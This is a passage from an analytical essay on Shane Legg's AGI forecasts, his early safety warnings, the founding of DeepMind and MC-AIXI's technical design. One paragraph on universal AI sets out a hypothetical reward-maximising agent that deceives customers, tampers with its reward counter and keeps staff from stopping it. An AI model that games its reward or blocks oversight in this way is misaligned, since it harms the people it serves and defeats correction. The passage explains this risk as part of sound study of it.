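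DeepMind's Gato came closer in 2022. It was a single network that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it didn't process sound. *The Scaling Exponent Hypothesis*, an essay on a personal website, says that Gato arguably fulfilled Legg's forecast three years late, and that GPT-2 had arguably fulfilled it in spirit on time. The claim about GPT-2 is generous, because it had only one of the abilities Legg listed. Still, he was only a few years off with a forecast that most researchers would have thought absurd.

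### The forecast up to 2026

In October 2023 Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* also reports that he saw an 80% chance before 2037, which is slightly more cautious than the 2011 curve. According to Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg*, he estimated in December 2025 that minimal AGI was one to five years away, and probably about two. Minimal AGI is his term for an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

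According to the same profile, Legg was already giving even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 in 2009. That simplifies the record slightly. In his 2009 post, he gave 2028 as an average and wrote of "roughly human level AGI". He named 2028 as the 50% year in the 2011 interview. Minimal AGI may also be an easier target than the one he had in mind then.

Legg repeated the 50% figure in a September 2026 interview with the *Financial Times*, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese summary, *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, had said that the world was now in the AGI era. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed that AGI had arrived. Legg, who had predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny the arrival of AGI, said it was too early to announce it. He doubted that the model met even OpenAI's own definition, which requires an AI to do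 most economically valuable cognitive work.

The reconstructed 2011 curve gave human-level AI about a 41% chance of arriving by mid-September 2026. In Legg's view it had not arrived by then, which leaves only about a 27% chance on the same curve that it will arrive by the end of 2028. Legg still said 50%, so he had become considerably more confident than his old forecast would have made him, unless the lower bar accounts for the difference.

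### Hassabis's forecasts

Hassabis used to forecast how many years away AGI was, rather than naming a date. For a long time he said it was at least five to ten years away, according to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, and in early 2026 he shortened this to three to five. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that in April he said there was a very good chance of AGI within five years, with computing power as the biggest bottleneck, and that in June he told an audience at Stanford's business school it would take three to five years, give or take at most one.

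Kanchwala also reported, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, that by October Hassabis was predicting AGI in two to three years and kept moving the date closer. 澎湃新闻 links the change partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, but better drug-design software is fairly weak evidence about general intelligence.

Hassabis's forecast of two to three years from October 2026, or late 2028 to late 2029, is compatible with Legg's, although it sounds later. Hassabis means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, including the originality to make discoveries like Einstein's. For example, minimal AGI could arrive in 2027 and Hassabis's version a year or two later.

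### The case against the forecast

Carl Shulman, who has written on AI risk, objected as soon as Legg published his 2009 range. In the comments on *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Shulman wrote that other people with similar knowledge disagreed, and that Legg needed a good explanation of why before he could be 90% sure of an 18-year window. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed neuroscience, AGI and computing trends gave roughly similar estimates, but admitted that his sample was probably biased. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist with expertise in AI and neuroscience, who disagreed very strongly. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right," and added that he didn't expect cognitive science to help much with AGI.

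That reply doesn't answer the objection, because Tenenbaum might have been wrong about how to build AGI and still have had good reasons to think it was hard. Legg's estimate was also early by the standards of the time, even among people interested in the subject. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* collects surveys that asked for the same three percentages, with the warning that some were informal and many respondents were not AI experts.

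| Forecast | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, June 2011 | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| Legg, December 2011 (reconstruction) | 2022 | 2027 | 2037 |
| AGI conference survey, 2009 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Future of Humanity Institute survey, 2011 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel's interviews, from 2011 | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Leading AI researchers, published 2014 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

A more general objection is that people are bad at this kind of forecast. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that experts did no better than anyone else. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years away, no matter when the forecaster was writing. In 2009, Legg's most likely year was 16 years away and his average was 19, both within that range. Computing trends aren't enough to fix the problem, because a forecaster also has to know how fast ideas will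 improve and how much computing power AGI would need with existing ideas. Nobody knew either in 2009.

There was also a technical reason for doubt. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* points out that people often learn from a few examples, while an image classifier may need 1,000 photos of bananas to recognise a banana 91% of the time. So a computer as fast as the brain may still learn far more slowly. Large models have since learned to do new tasks from a few examples, but only after training on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

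These objections show that Legg wasn't justified in giving such a narrow range in 2009, but they are less persuasive as evidence that his date was wrong. Bad forecasts typically keep moving back, so that AGI is always 20 years away. Legg kept the same date for more than 25 years, while other people's forecasts moved towards it. By 2023 the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton both estimated that AI would surpass human level in 5 to 20 years. Still, a forecaster who gets a date roughly right may just be lucky, especially if he is one of many who tried.

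### The warning in the thesis

Legg ended his thesis by asking whether building intelligent machines was a good idea. He went through several approaches and claimed only that it wasn't obvious they would all fail. Since the effects would be immense, he thought even a small chance of success in the foreseeable future was reason enough to prepare. This argument doesn't depend on the forecast being right.

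Legg expected the effects to be immense because people dominate other animals through intelligence, not strength or speed. He quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Legg thought the result could be unprecedented wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario".

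He wanted the work to start early because ethical progress is slow. People had debated racial and gender equality for centuries, he wrote, and many parts of the world still didn't accept them. If researchers waited until intelligent machines seemed imminent, they wouldn't have time to think the issues through. Yet most academics avoided the subject, which he described as almost taboo.

In his thesis, Legg recommends the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small organisation concerned with the safety of advanced AI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He also notes that its main researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had published nothing in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. When Legg completed his doctorate, he won a $10,000 prize from the institute's Canadian counterpart. The prize is evidence of who was paying attention to this kind of work in 2008, but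 it is weak evidence that the argument was sound, since the judges presumably shared his concerns.

At a meeting in London on 31 October 2009, Legg warned of what he called the Halloween scenario, according to Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*. By the early 2020s, he supposed, desktop computers would perform $10^{15}$ operations per second, and researchers would have powerful learning algorithms and a fair understanding of reinforcement learning in the brain. Many groups would be building brain-like AGI, and the most promising would get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than their desktops. There would still be no practical theory of how to make such a system safe.

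Universal AI was a small part of this talk. Legg described how MC-AIXI, the computable approximation of AIXI, had learned noughts and crosses, simple mazes and a version of Pac-Man without being given a strategy for any of them. These results made general learning algorithms look more plausible, but the scenario depended on hardware, neural networks and neuroscience.

Legg disagreed with the Singularity Institute about how to make AGI safe. As he saw it, the institute believed that only a centrally coordinated project to build a provably correct system could be safe. In an August 2009 blog post, which *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes, he replied that relying on a single such project "spells almost certain failure". He preferred an organisation that would fund several AGI teams, drop those that made no progress, and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team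 began to make serious progress, the organisation would shift its focus to making that team's design as safe as possible.

### The 2011 interview on danger

Kruel also asked Legg how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction. Legg thought that people would probably die out eventually and that technology would play some part. He put the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and didn't think anybody had a good estimate. These figures assume the AI is badly built. Legg gave no number for how likely that was, so they are not his overall probability that AI will destroy humanity.

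Legg thought prolonged human suffering was quite unlikely. If a superintelligent machine decided to get rid of people, he said, "I think it would do so pretty efficiently."

He nevertheless ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens. He wanted much more money for reducing the risk from AI but saw the main obstacle as cultural. He expected serious work to stay on the fringe until researchers believed that human-level AI might come in their lifetimes. He thought awareness was too low but also worried about it rising, because by the time mainstream researchers became concerned, companies or governments might be panicking in secret and starting an arms race.

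Legg was less dramatic than Good about the pace of self-improvement. He expected the people who understood a human-level system to scale it up well beyond human ability, after which the machine would probably improve itself. This might happen very fast, or it might not happen at all, because even the best possible algorithms might gain less and less from extra computing power. When asked what milestone would indicate that human-level AI was within five years, he suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw sights and sounds and transfer what it learned between them.

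He also doubted that anyone could make AI provably safe before knowing how it would work, which he called a chicken and egg problem. This makes the Halloween scenario harder to avoid, because researchers can't do most of the safety work until they have something close to AGI, and by then they may have little time left.

Legg had much the same worry fifteen years later. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the September 2026 interview he said AI's abilities were growing "very, very fast" and that the industry must not let them get ahead of safety. He thought it was worth considering a proposal to slow the release of the most advanced models without stopping research.

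### Whether the theory supports the worry

The closing chapter of the thesis contains almost no mathematics, but universal AI supports its argument. Legg defines an intelligent agent as one that can achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which is also a fair description of a powerful agent. Legg made this connection himself, writing that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power.

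The other support is that AIXI maximises whatever number it receives as reward, and nothing in its definition favours numbers that reflect human interests. Suppose a company rewards such an agent each time a counter records a sale. The agent could raise the count by selling things, deceiving customers or tampering with the counter, and it would choose whichever it expected to bring the most reward. If it expected the staff to stop the tampering, it would also have a reason to keep them away from the counter. A goal that leaves out something people care about is enough to cause this, even without malice. Philosophers later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the general idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

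The theory shows that great intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims, but not how likely bad aims are. Universal AI takes the reward as given, so it can't be used to predict which goals engineers would choose or what a trained system would pursue. A bad choice of reference machine can also make AIXI follow almost any rule, including a harmless one. AIXI's definition places the agent outside its environment, so the theory has no natural way to describe somebody switching the agent off or the agent rewriting its own program, which are among the situations that worry people most. Legg mentions in the thesis that one doctoral student, Nick Hay, was looking into whether AIXI could help with the study of safety at all.

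### The case against the worry

Ben Goertzel, Legg's former employer, accepted that AGI was possible but rejected the more extreme fears about it. In an October 2010 essay carried by IEET, a technology think tank, he called one of these fears the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea". It holds that anyone who builds advanced AGI is highly likely to bring about the end of the human race. Legg's range of 5% to 50% for badly built AI is a weaker claim, so rejecting the Scary Idea does not necessarily refute his estimate.

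A better reply to Legg is that developers don't pick goals at random, but choose what to train for, test the result and change it if they don't like it. Even if countless possible goals would be disastrous for people, that matters only if this process is unreliable, which is a question about real systems that AIXI can't settle.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, told Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn in 2011 that he expected a person working with a computer to surpass unaided people in any given field, including the study of intelligence, before a computer did so alone (GiveWell, 2011). He thought researchers would therefore probably have much better tools for thinking about AGI before anyone built it, and that those tools could make the safety work of 2011 irrelevant.

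Legg could accept most of Karnofsky's argument. He also expected people to do the early scaling, and he doubted that abstract safety work would get far without a real design to study. They disagree about whether the better tools will arrive early enough, and whether people racing to build AGI will stop to use them. Karnofsky's argument depends on gradual progress, so it works poorly if the last steps take a few months.

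Legg's case is weakest where he moves from a small probability to a duty to prepare. Many unlikely events would be immensely important, and nobody can prepare for all of them. He needed a reason to put AI ahead of the others, and in 2008 his reasons were rough estimates of the brain's computing power and a general faith in progress. Those were enough to justify a few people studying the problem, which is about all he asked for in the thesis.

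## How did the three founders come to start a company to build general intelligence?

Legg was working at the Gatsby Unit at University College London and warning audiences about the dangers of AGI when he met Hassabis there in about 2009. By November 2010 they and Suleyman had founded a company to build AGI. Most of the evidence about the time in between comes from people recalling it many years later.

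The fullest account is *The Infinity Machine*, a 2026 book by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby. He talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, so his account probably leans towards Hassabis's view. Hodson's earlier magazine article, *DeepMind and Google* (about 2019), drew on 25 sources, but most were anonymous and Hassabis refused to be interviewed.

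Anyone trying to work out which founder had which idea in 2009 depends on people's memories, and even honest memories can change over time. Legg said on DeepMind's podcast in 2022 that he had "always felt" there was an even chance of AGI by around 2030, according to the excerpts in *DeepMind* (2022). In 2011 he had said 2028, so his memory was slightly off.

### How Legg and Hassabis met

Accounts differ on how Hassabis and Legg met. According to a biographical note from Frontier Voices, they met at the Gatsby Unit while studying how the brain's algorithms are organised. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby, reports that they met at a lecture on AI safety. Both could be true, since they could have worked at the unit for months before one heard the other speak.

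The notice for a public talk that Legg gave in this period opens with the questions of what had happened to AI's original goal of creating an intelligent machine, and whether anyone was closer to it than 20 or 30 years before. There is no evidence that Hassabis attended, though these questions would have appealed to him.

How Hassabis and Legg met matters a little for the history of the company. If they met over neuroscience, they started from a shared interest in how to build AGI, but if Hassabis first heard Legg lecture on safety, he knew from the beginning that Legg thought AGI could be a catastrophe.

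Legg may not have been Hassabis's first choice. David Silver, his friend from Cambridge, had worked himself to exhaustion as a programmer at Hassabis's games studio, Elixir. According to *Book Review*, millicosm's review of Mallaby's book, Silver still felt burned by the experience, so Hassabis turned to Legg. Silver joined DeepMind later and led its work on the board game Go.

### Why they chose a company

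Both men already worked at a university, the usual place for research that is far from yielding a product. But Legg recalled in 2022 that ten or twelve years earlier the field had regarded AGI as "lunatic fringe". Researchers rolled their eyes and walked away when he mentioned it, and some of them later applied for jobs at DeepMind.

University groups depend on grants, and other researchers in the field help decide who gets them. An honest application to build AGI would probably have failed. Legg and Hassabis could have asked for money to study something narrower, but then they would have had to spend much of their time on it. A company needs only one or two willing investors, who don't have to care what the rest of the field thinks.

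Hassabis had also run a company, Elixir, though not successfully. It spent years on *Republic: The Revolution*, a political simulation so ambitious that the studio eventually released a cut-down version, to lukewarm reviews. Charles Matthews, who taught Hassabis Go at Cambridge, told Hodson he believed that Hassabis had founded Elixir simply to gain managerial experience, which is a generous account of a business that failed. In a June 2026 interview at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) published as a transcript, Hassabis similarly described his work in games as preparation for running start-ups and large engineering projects. The experience did prove useful, but he may see more of a plan in hindsight than he had at the time.

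In 2009 Legg had proposed an organisation that would fund several AGI teams. DeepMind was instead a single company with a single research programme. That was closer to what Hassabis wanted, because by Mallaby's account he imagined bringing elite scientists together in a secluded research centre to create safe superintelligence.

Hassabis told his Stanford audience that he would have found some way to work on AI "in academia or wherever" if the company had failed. Starting a company therefore had more effect on how fast he could go and how many people he could hire than on what he worked on.

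The founders stayed close to University College London. Their first office was across the road, in the attic of a terraced house on Russell Square. Many early recruits came from Europe, and Hodson notes that there DeepMind was further from the attention of Google and Facebook. But Hassabis remembers that Britain had few venture capitalists to raise money from, and that his plan confused the ones he approached.

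### What Suleyman added

Suleyman, who was not a scientist, had known Hassabis since they were young. Hodson reports that Hassabis, while still at school, told Suleyman that the world needed grand simulations to solve its toughest social problems. According to tianpan.co's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), another summary of Mallaby's book, Hassabis recruited him to DeepMind years later with a pitch at a poker game.

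The school conversation helps explain why Suleyman, who had worked on a telephone helpline and human rights policy, would join an AI company. He already knew that Hassabis wanted to use computers on social problems, and he could find that attractive without caring about Solomonoff induction or even neuroscience.

Suleyman had a different idea of where to start. The blog technbiz's summary of Mallaby associates him with social equity and applying AI, and Legg with formal definitions, forecasts and the risk to human survival. According to millicosm, Legg talked about radically extending human life and Hassabis dreamed of working out protein structures, while Suleyman would talk to nurses and find out that they needed better pagers.

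The same review says that Suleyman never believed in a superintelligence that would transform life on Earth. If the reviewer's judgement is right, he didn't share the expectation that had brought the other two founders together. He could still have thought the company would produce useful things while pursuing AGI.

Suleyman had also helped start an organisation and worked in government, which was useful in a company whose other founders wanted to do research. There is less evidence of his business sense in 2010 than of his social aims, and most of the evidence of his business sense comes from his later work leading DeepMind's health care projects.

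### Two talks in San Francisco

The Singularity Summit was an annual conference for people who took the idea of superhuman AI seriously. The Singularity Institute founded it in 2006 with the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*. It usually had about 25 speakers and an audience of more than 800. Hassabis and Legg both spoke there in August 2010.

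Hassabis told the audience that researchers had tried two main routes to AGI and that both were mistaken. Some had tried to write down all the rules a thinking machine would need. This approach had been popular in the 1980s and 1990s but hadn't produced the results people wanted, and Hassabis thought the workings of the mind were too subtle to describe as rules. Others were trying to copy the brain's physical networks in a computer, a task he compared in size to mapping every star in the universe.

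He also thought that people copying the brain's wiring were looking at the wrong level of detail. His example was someone who tries to understand Microsoft Excel by examining the computer's transistors. A programmer who wants to write another spreadsheet has to know that a cell can hold a formula and that changing one number updates the others. The new program can run on a machine with different transistors.

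Hassabis proposed to study the brain's software, meaning the methods it uses to process information, and to build programs that use the same methods. He thought this was becoming possible because brain scanners could now show activity while a person performed a task. For example, studies suggested that the brain replays experiences during sleep and draws general lessons from them, and he wanted AI researchers to build systems that did something similar.

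This plan depends on neuroscientists knowing enough about how the brain works, and Hodson doubts that they did. In 2018 a team of Australian researchers questioned the findings of Hassabis's doctoral work. The objection is less damaging than it sounds, because an engineer can test an idea from a theory of the brain on a computer. If replaying old experiences helps a program to learn, it doesn't matter much whether sleeping brains work that way. But unreliable neuroscience is a worse guide to which ideas are worth testing.

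Hodson gives the title of Hassabis's talk as "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", but a forum post, *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010), gives it as "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI". The post is better evidence because it dates from the year of the talk, and the title it gives shows that Hassabis wasn't relying on neuroscience alone.

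Legg's talk, "Universal measures of intelligence", was about how to tell whether an AI is intelligent, whatever its design. He presented a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, which automatically ran an AI program through more than 1,000 environments and gave it a score. Legg had tried the test on MC-AIXI, the computable approximation of AIXI. An attendee described the test that week in Bayesian Investor's *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010) and called the talk the most interesting of the conference.

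Like the Legg-Hutter measure, the formula behind the test included a term for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Legg didn't define the set of environments in the talk, saying that would take a 50-page paper. He had done a good deal of the work in the previous week. He said he trusted his selection because different subsets of the environments produced roughly similar scores, and because a person who tried a small sample found some easy, some very challenging and some too hard to understand.

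Neither reason showed whether the environments resembled anything an AI would meet in the real world. The attendee suspected that they might favour the kind of thing MC-AIXI does well. If they did, every subset could share the same bias, so agreement between subsets would not reveal it. Including both easy and hard problems would not rule it out either.

The attendee did see a use for AIQ in forecasting. Researchers could score each year's best program and some clever people, then estimate when programs would reach human level. He also worried that someone with enough computing power might use the test to breed programs, keeping the highest scorers in each generation, and end up with a superhuman intelligence hostile to people. Legg himself had suggested this use of his measure in his thesis.

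The two talks could have formed one research plan, with Hassabis looking for methods in the brain and Legg's test measuring whether the resulting programs were becoming more general. But a researcher could easily accept one and ignore the other, because Hassabis's argument didn't need a universal measure of intelligence and Legg's test worked the same way for programs that had nothing in common with the brain.

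### How Founders Fund came to invest

Hassabis's opening slide had a blue swirl in one corner with the name DeepMind underneath. This was the first public reference to the company, three months before its official founding on 15 November. According to Hodson, the lecture was an excuse to meet Thiel. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited to the Summit because he wanted one minute with him.

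In Mallaby's version, as millicosm retells it, Legg brought the two of them to the Summit and introduced Hassabis to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, who introduced them both to Thiel. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) also credits Yudkowsky with helping to connect DeepMind to Thiel, and with inspiring one of its co-founders, presumably Legg. These accounts are compatible if Hassabis was looking for a way to reach Thiel and Legg knew the people who could provide one. They agree on Yudkowsky's role, but both date from about fifteen years after the events.

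Hassabis says in DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019) that his love of chess also helped him get start-up funding. As he tells it, he knew that Thiel played, so he talked to him about chess instead of his company. He suggested that the game works so well because the bishop and the knight are worth about the same but have very different powers. Thiel was interested and invited the founders to make a proper pitch.

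Yudkowsky's introduction got the founders a hearing, and DeepMind raised £2 million, of which Hodson attributes £1.4 million to Thiel. Summaries of Mallaby's account give more of the credit to Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund. Nosek championed the investment when most people saw AI as a dead end, according to Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), and Thiel encouraged such bets by giving his partners autonomy.

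Thiel had his own reasons to listen. At the 2009 Summit he had said his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to escape economic decline. Legg feared almost the opposite, that AGI would arrive before anyone knew how to make it safe. They could still agree that someone should start building AGI, though Legg presumably wanted it done carefully.

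Mallaby writes that Thiel was comfortable backing DeepMind in 2010 partly because few others would, and that by late 2012 he didn't want to invest more because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. Thiel was already convinced that AGI mattered and was looking for neglected companies. None of this suggests that universal AI persuaded him.

Hassabis remembers that the founders took no salary and that the funds were running out while their first program was still failing to win a point at the video game *Pong*.

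### "Solve intelligence"

DeepMind's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Hodson reports that the wording was the same at the founding as in 2019, and Hassabis repeated it in 2026 as steps one and two of the business plan he had shown to investors. Both are later reports of the wording, but the goal of building general intelligence has better support because AGI appears in the 2010 listing of Hassabis's talk.

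"Solve" can mean to understand something or to build it. Hassabis said in 2026 that it meant building AGI, and ideally also learning what intelligence is on the way. A company could build AGI without learning what intelligence is, if nobody could explain why the system worked. Hassabis hoped that AGI, once built, would help people understand their own minds, including consciousness, creativity and dreaming.

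The second step relies on the system built in the first being general. Hassabis reasoned that a learning system built in the right way could be applied to almost anything. He had loved physics at school and wanted answers to big questions such as the nature of time, but he thought there were too many for one lifetime. So he decided to build a tool that would help the best scientists answer them faster. By "everything else" he mainly meant science and medicine.

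Suleyman could read the same words as a promise to work on poverty or health care, and Legg as a description of what follows from superintelligence. The phrase was vague enough to suit all three founders, which is probably one reason it lasted.

The pitch also seems to have varied with the listener. At the Summit, Hassabis could say "AGI" to an audience of believers, though Hodson reports that he hesitated before saying it. He had also sketched a more ordinary business, in which DeepMind would design games to pay for its research. He told the *Observer*, a British newspaper, that AGI would eventually master problems including cancer, climate change and financial systems. These versions are compatible, but an investor who had heard only about the games would have had a poor idea of the company's purpose.

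### Where the goal came from

Hassabis wanted to build intelligent machines long before he met Legg. He says he has had this aim for more than 30 years, since he was a teenager reading Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book on minds and formal systems, and biographies of Alan Turing and the physicist Richard Feynman. In 1997, soon after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, he told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human Go player. Matthews remembers that Hassabis, at 20, had a list of things to do before he could work on AI at the level he wanted.

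These are all memories, most of them told after Hassabis had become famous for AI. His actions at the time are more convincing. He worked on the AI in commercial games, then left the industry for a doctorate on memory and imagination, which suggests he wanted to do more than sell games. Still, his choices show an interest in minds and machines more clearly than a plan to build AGI.

Legg had also worked on AI and forecast its arrival before he studied under Hutter, so even he didn't get the goal from universal AI. The theory gave him an exact definition of that goal and a way to compare the intelligence of machines without measuring them against people.

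Legg brought three things to the company that Hassabis seems to have lacked: a formal definition of intelligence, a public forecast that AGI would arrive within the working lives of the people he wanted to recruit, and a place in a small network of believers in AGI who had money or knew someone who did. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd".

### What would have been different without Legg?

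Hassabis would probably have tried to build general AI even without Legg. He says so, and although a founder's memory isn't a neutral source, his career before 2009 supports the claim. His methods would probably have been similar too, since he proposed to take them from neuroscience and machine learning.

Without Legg, the company might have started quite differently. British investors didn't understand the plan, and Legg knew the people who could reach Thiel. Hassabis might have reached Thiel anyway, since he had been looking for a way into the Summit, and he had raised money for a games studio before. But he could easily have started a year or two later, or with less money, or with a company that made games and did AI research on the side. Thiel was losing interest by late 2012, so after a long delay DeepMind might have missed out on its main early investor.

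The theory played an indirect part in this. Legg's thesis won a prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian counterpart in 2008. In June 2010, two months before the Summit, Michael Anissimov, who worked for the institute, recommended Legg's work to a sceptical blogger. In World of Weird Things' *Measuring a Computer's IQ the Singularity Way* (2010), the blogger was pleased to find some real mathematics but objected that Legg's formula measured how well an agent does in a game of probability. Legg's talk at the Summit was also about the universal measure.

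So universal AI helped make Legg known to the people who could introduce him to an investor. The theory was useful as a credential, even though nobody needed it to design anything. This evidence comes from 2008 and 2010, which makes it more reliable than most of the founding story. Legg might still have known these people without the theory, because he had been in the same circles since his time with Goertzel.

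It is harder to tell whether Legg changed what Hassabis meant by intelligence. Hassabis's description in 2026 of a general learning system that could be applied to almost anything sounds a lot like the definition that Legg and Hutter published in 2007. But he gave it after sixteen years of working with Legg, and may have picked up the wording from him. He could also have reached the same idea from games. Having learned chess, then poker, then Go, he already had a reason to think that one learner can master many tasks.

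Without Legg, the company would probably have talked less about AGI. He had helped popularize the term, which gave the founders a short way to say that they weren't trying to build another chess computer. They might also have paid less attention to risk at the start. Legg's influence is easier to see here, because he had been writing about the dangers since at least 2008.

### The claim from IDSIA

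Jürgen Schmidhuber, a director of IDSIA, the Swiss institute where Legg did his doctorate, has long argued that DeepMind owes much more to his lab. He points out that two of DeepMind's first four members, Legg and the researcher Daan Wierstra, came from the lab, and that they were the first people at the company with doctorates in AI.

There is good evidence for the connection. Schmidhuber co-advised the thesis that Legg defended in 2008, and Hutter had developed much of universal AI at the institute. Legg stayed in touch with the group after he moved to London. In March 2010 he chaired a session on universal search at the AGI conference, according to the AGI Conference's *AGI-10 Press Release* (2010), and Schmidhuber was an author of at least three of the session's papers. One of them, "Frontier Search", won the conference's best paper prize.

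The lab's connection to one founder doesn't make it the source of the company. Legg was interested in AGI and Solomonoff induction before he went to Switzerland, and Hutter, his main supervisor, had moved to the Australian National University by the time Legg defended his thesis. Hassabis had developed his own aims in games and neuroscience. The founders met in London, and most of the first money came from California.

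The conference session also shows how far DeepMind's plan was from the lab's work on universal AI. Universal search tries possible programs in a systematic order to find one that solves a problem, usually giving shorter programs more time. It is one way researchers hoped to turn the theory into something a computer could run. Five months after Legg chaired that session, Hassabis presented DeepMind to the public as a company that would take its ideas from the brain.

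## Did DeepMind's game-playing systems follow the theory?

DeepMind spent most of its first decade building programs that learned to play games. Universal AI influenced how researchers tested these programs more than how they designed them, although the theory included a design.

### Approximating AIXI directly

That design was MC-AIXI, the program on which Legg had tried his intelligence test in 2010. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes how it works. The team included Hutter and David Silver, Hassabis's friend from Cambridge. No computer can carry out AIXI's prediction or planning, so the team replaced both with approximations that need less computation.

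For prediction they used context trees. The agent receives its observations and rewards as a string of bits, and a context tree predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. A small tree might look only at the last bit, keeping one count of what followed a 0 and another of what followed a 1. A larger tree might also check the bit before that. If a tree has seen $a$ zeros and $b$ ones in the current context, it gives the next bit a probability of

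$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

of being 1. After three ones and no zeros, that is 87.5%.

The agent averages the predictions of every tree up to a fixed depth. Small trees start with more weight, and trees that predict well gain weight. With a depth limit of two bits, there are only five trees. The one that ignores the past starts with half the weight, and the other four start with an eighth each. In general, a tree whose shape takes $n$ bits to write down starts with a weight of $2^{-n}$. This is Solomonoff's rule with trees in place of programs. In most of its tests, the agent looked back up to 96 bits, which allows too many trees to list, but a technique called context tree weighting calculates the exact average in time proportional to the depth.

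Before each action, MC-AIXI uses the predictor to simulate hundreds of possible futures a few steps ahead, drawing observations and rewards from the predictor's probabilities. It concentrates on actions that have gone well in these simulations but also tries those it has tried less often, and it takes the action with the best average result. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, already worked well in Go programs.

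One of the tests involves a tiger behind one door and a pot of gold behind another. The agent gains 10 points for opening the door to the gold and loses 100 for opening the door to the tiger. It can also give up 1 point to listen, which reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door after listening once loses 6.5 points on average, because $0.85\times10-0.15\times100=-6.5$. If a second listen agrees with the first, the agent can be 97% sure where the tiger is, and opening the other door gains about 6.7 points on average. MC-AIXI learned to play this game nearly perfectly from rewards alone, but it needed 25,000 steps of experience, and each decision took more than ten seconds of computing.

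The agent also came close to the best possible play in a three-card version of poker after five million steps, and in noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random. The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent couldn't see the whole maze. It learned to find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

The agent in that maze received only 16 bits of observation per step, such as whether a ghost was in view. One Atari screen has 33,600 pixels of 7 bits each, or about 235,000 bits. A tree that uses the last 96 bits would cover fewer than 14 of those pixels. A deeper tree would need an enormous amount of experience, because it learns about each context separately and can't easily recognise a spaceship that has moved a few pixels to the left. Veness and colleagues acknowledged that it would be unrealistic to expect their agent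 to handle real images or sound, though they were optimistic about extending it.

### A test with many games

Researchers at the University of Alberta, including Joel Veness, soon built a test for general agents out of old video games. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues introduced software that lets a program play games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. The program receives the screen and the change in score, and chooses among 18 joystick actions. The console had more than 500 games, from shooters to puzzles.

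Bellemare and colleagues wanted tasks that were varied enough to test generality and interesting enough to resemble problems that agents might face in practice. They also wanted tasks designed by someone else, so that researchers couldn't favour their own methods. They proposed tuning a program on a few games and then testing it on others. In their own experiments, one method did reasonably well on the five games used for tuning but much worse on the 50 used for testing.

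The theory's influence is clear here. The opening paragraph cites Hutter's book and Legg's thesis as attempts to formalise general AI, and the test puts one agent in many environments with only a reward to guide it.

The Arcade Learning Environment does not weight games by simplicity. If it did, one game would decide almost the whole score, and the benchmark would be useless. A 4-kilobyte game cartridge holds 32,768 bits, and a 2-kilobyte one holds half as many. If neither program could be shortened, the Legg-Hutter measure would give the smaller game $2^{16{,}384}$ times the weight of the larger. The researchers kept the idea of a wide range of environments, but the range came from the games that human designers had made.

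*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) credits the test with encouraging researchers to build more general agents. But the console responds to the same moves in the same way every time, so a program could succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. The paper recommends having the console sometimes repeat the previous action, which disrupts a memorised sequence.

### How the deep Q-network learned

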